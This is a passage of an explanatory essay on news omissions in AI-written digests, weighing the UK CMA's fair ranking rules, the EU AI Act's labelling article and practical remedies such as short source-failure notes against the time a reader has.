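The fair ranking rules come closer to reducing omissions because they affect which sources reach the reader. According to the CMA, they cover AI Overviews as well as ordinary results. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) forbids Google from considering whether a publisher advertises with it, has a commercial agreement with it or has exercised a legal right. This should prevent some deliberate favouritism. But a ranking system could apply the same objective quality test to every site and still place a small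 local paper too low for a summary to include it. The complaints process is for publishers, so it doesn't help a reader who missed a story. These UK rules apply only to Google, not to ChatGPT or other companies' digests.

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act covers AI-generated text published to inform the public. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) explains that the article doesn't require a label on all content made with AI. The duty depends on how a publisher organizes editorial oversight and responsibility, so a newsroom that reviews AI text and takes responsibility for it may not need a label. It is less clear how the rule applies to a private digest that an assistant writes for one person. A label saying that AI wrote the digest wouldn't reveal that it left out the water notice.

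If a law required summarizers to include all important news, a regulator would have to decide which news was important. The FTC chairman's letter about Apple News shows how quickly such a question can become political. A narrower duty would be easier to defend. It could require companies to record the sources they searched and rejected, and to tell users when they couldn't reach a source the user had asked for.

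### Would these remedies defeat the purpose of triage?

People use digests to save time, so some remedies that add facts, labels or lists could make them useless. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word digest takes about 75 seconds to read, and printing 55 rejected headlines underneath would add more than two minutes. A general warning under every story that the summary may be incomplete would take less time to read, but readers would soon learn to ignore it.

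Other remedies add little or no reading. In one example from Ri and colleagues, an annotator had marked three passages in articles about Joe Biden. The ordinary summary covered one of them in 43 words, while the specially trained model's summary covered all three in 53. The longer sentence is harder to read, but the ten extra words don't make it useless, so the need for a usable length doesn't explain why the ordinary summary left out the other two points. Lee and colleagues' instruction to keep the context of each main point also reduced distortions at almost the same length.

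Short notes can be worth including when they are specific. "No new water notices. Could not open the council's website" takes about three seconds to read and gives a resident something to act on. Checking 60 rejected headlines once a month might take five minutes, or ten seconds a day. The rest can stay behind a link for people who want it.

A reader should still compare the time these checks take with the time needed to read the news itself. If she spends ten minutes a day checking a digest that takes just over a minute to read, she would probably learn more from ten minutes with the local paper.
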